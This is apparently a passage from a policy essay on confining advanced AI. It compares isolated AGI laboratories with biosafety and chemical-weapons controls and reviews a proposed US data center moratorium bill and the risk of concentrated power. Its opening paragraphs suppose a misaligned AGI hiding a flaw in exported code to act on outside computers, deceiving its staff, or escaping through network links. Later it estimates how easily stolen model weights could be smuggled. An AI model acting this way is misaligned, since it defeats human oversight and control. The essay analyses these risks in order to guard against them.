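Both proposals would end the race between companies. This would make the work considerably safer, because the laboratory could take a year to investigate a strange result. Governments would also have one facility to guard instead of a dozen.

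An isolated AGI is useful only if its results, such as a drug design or a program, can leave the facility. Chemists can test the drug like any other. A program of several million lines is much harder to check, and a misaligned AGI could hide a flaw in it that lets the AGI act on computers elsewhere. The AGI could also try to persuade or deceive the people who work with it. The facility would therefore need strict rules about what may leave. Letting nothing out would be safest, but it would remove most of the reason for building the AGI.

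Hogarth's condition for letting an AGI leave is also much stricter than it sounds. Mathematicians can prove that a program has a precisely stated property, but nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a system that acts in the real world. If the law required proof, the AGI might never leave, but if it accepted the laboratory's own judgment, the decision would fall to staff who had spent years building the system.

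Scher and colleagues reject a joint international project as an alternative to the halt they propose, because an international body would know no better than a company how to align an AGI. But they suggest that a cautious, globally monitored project could be one of the conditions for lifting the halt. Halting first seems right, since it would give governments time to test the security of such a laboratory on weaker systems.

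### Comparison with germs and nerve agents

People who want to confine AI often compare it to other dangerous research. In 2023 Anthropic based its AI safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for germs. At the highest, level 4, staff wear sealed suits or handle the germs inside sealed cabinets, and the building filters its air and sterilizes its waste.

Even good biological laboratories leak. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright, in England, probably through damaged drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The site's managers had considered the doors and the air but neglected the drains. AI companies could easily make a similar mistake by overlooking a network connection.

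Scher and colleagues want countries to draw on their experience of restricting research on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a close parallel to their monitored sites. A country that makes the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes, such as testing gas masks, must make most of them at a "single small-scale facility", which international inspectors visit. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 liters, and the country may never have more than one tonne of these chemicals in total.

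| | Dangerous germs | Nerve agents | AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the facility holds | Living samples | Up to a tonne of chemicals | Chips and model weights |
| How it could multiply outside | By infecting hosts | Only if someone makes more | By copying files onto other chips |
| How it could get out | Air, waste, an infected worker | Theft or a leak | Theft, a network connection or its own actions |
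| What inspectors can measure | Seals, filters, samples | Size of vessels, weight of chemicals | Number and use of chips |

The comparison with chemical weapons works well for chips. Like reaction vessels, they are physical objects that limit how much a facility can produce, and an inspector can count them. The comparison works badly for the model, because a country that smuggles out one copy can make as many more as it has chips to run them on. To make more of a smuggled nerve agent, it would need another facility.

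Smuggling a model is also easier. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in less than half an hour. Keep the Future Human points out that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, which is why Aguirre would rather control hardware.

Germs and AGI can both copy themselves, but AGI could also travel over a network and look for the weakest part of the building that holds it. A biologist has to be in the room to work with a virus, while thousands of customers in other countries may use an AI model every second. Even a perfectly guarded site can affect the whole world through those connections. Confining AGI the way laboratories confine viruses would therefore mean cutting off remote users as well as guarding the building, and few AI companies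 could survive that.

### Keeping data centers out

Some proposed laws would exclude AI facilities from an area. The broadest, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers throughout the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, and it has not passed.

The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its equipment with liquid. This second test applies even to sites that do no AI work, so it could prevent a national laboratory from upgrading a supercomputer used for physics.

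The bill partly responds to concerns about AGI. Its findings cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe us out, and a public call to prohibit superintelligence. But most of the conditions for ending the moratorium address other issues. Congress would have to pass laws to prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth, protect electricity bills and the climate, let affected communities reject a data center, rule out subsidies and create union jobs.

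The only condition that bears directly on AGI is that the government would have to review AI products before their release, partly to ensure that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". A company could meet this condition and still use a dangerous system internally, because it would not be releasing a product.

The Energy Secretary could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, and would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water, energy, noise, wages and finances. The reports would not have to cover which models the data center trains.

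The moratorium would slow AGI by limiting the growth of computing power, but existing data centers could keep operating. A developer that couldn't build a new one might move chips from serving customers to research, so the moratorium could make chatbots scarcer without delaying AGI by much.

Developers could avoid a ban of this kind by building in other countries, so the bill would also restrict exports. From the day it became law, the Commerce Secretary would have to block exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The United States would not yet have passed such laws, and probably no other country would have either. Read literally, the bill would cut off Britain and Japan as well as China. This would make relocation much harder, but it would also give other countries a strong reason to buy chips from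 a rival supplier or become one.

Local bans don't stop developers from building elsewhere. In 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers after residents objected to a large project near the city's wells. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and electricity, and many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Neither measure was meant to stop AGI. Moving a data center elsewhere solves the problem for a town worried about its water but does nothing for a government worried about AGI.

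### Concentrated power and rival states

A zone that keeps most people away from AGI gives power to whoever controls the zone. MAGIC is the extreme case because, if it succeeded, the people who ran it would control the world's only AGI, and no competitor could check their claims about its abilities. To limit that power, member states could appoint a board with a veto for each major power, publish safety results and rotate the inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest comparable safeguards for their own agreement, including shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. None of these safeguards would help much if the staff or the host government seized the AGI.

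The host government is a particular problem because any laboratory has to be on some country's territory. Neither China nor the United States would easily accept a site in the other country. A neutral country would be better politically, but either power could overrun a small one. Chips that needed regular permission from both governments to keep running would make seizing the laboratory less tempting, since the machines would soon stop. The country that seized it might still have time to copy the model weights and run them on its own chips.

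Governments had a similar argument in 1946, when the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and would not give up its veto over punishments, and the plan failed. If an American company were ahead in AI, governments would face the same question of who has to stop first.

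Monitored chip sites would be a better starting point than a single laboratory. They concentrate power less, because companies would still own the chips, many countries would have some, and anyone could use existing models. They also depend less on trust in one institution, because American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other as well as the chips.

A single shared laboratory is safe only if every other project stops, because otherwise it is one more competitor in the race. But if governments managed to stop every other project, they would have much less reason to build an AGI soon. The best answer to this objection is that a ban may not hold forever. Governments that expected secret projects to succeed eventually might prefer to have a shared laboratory ready before that happened, rather than let a country that broke the ban build the first AGI.
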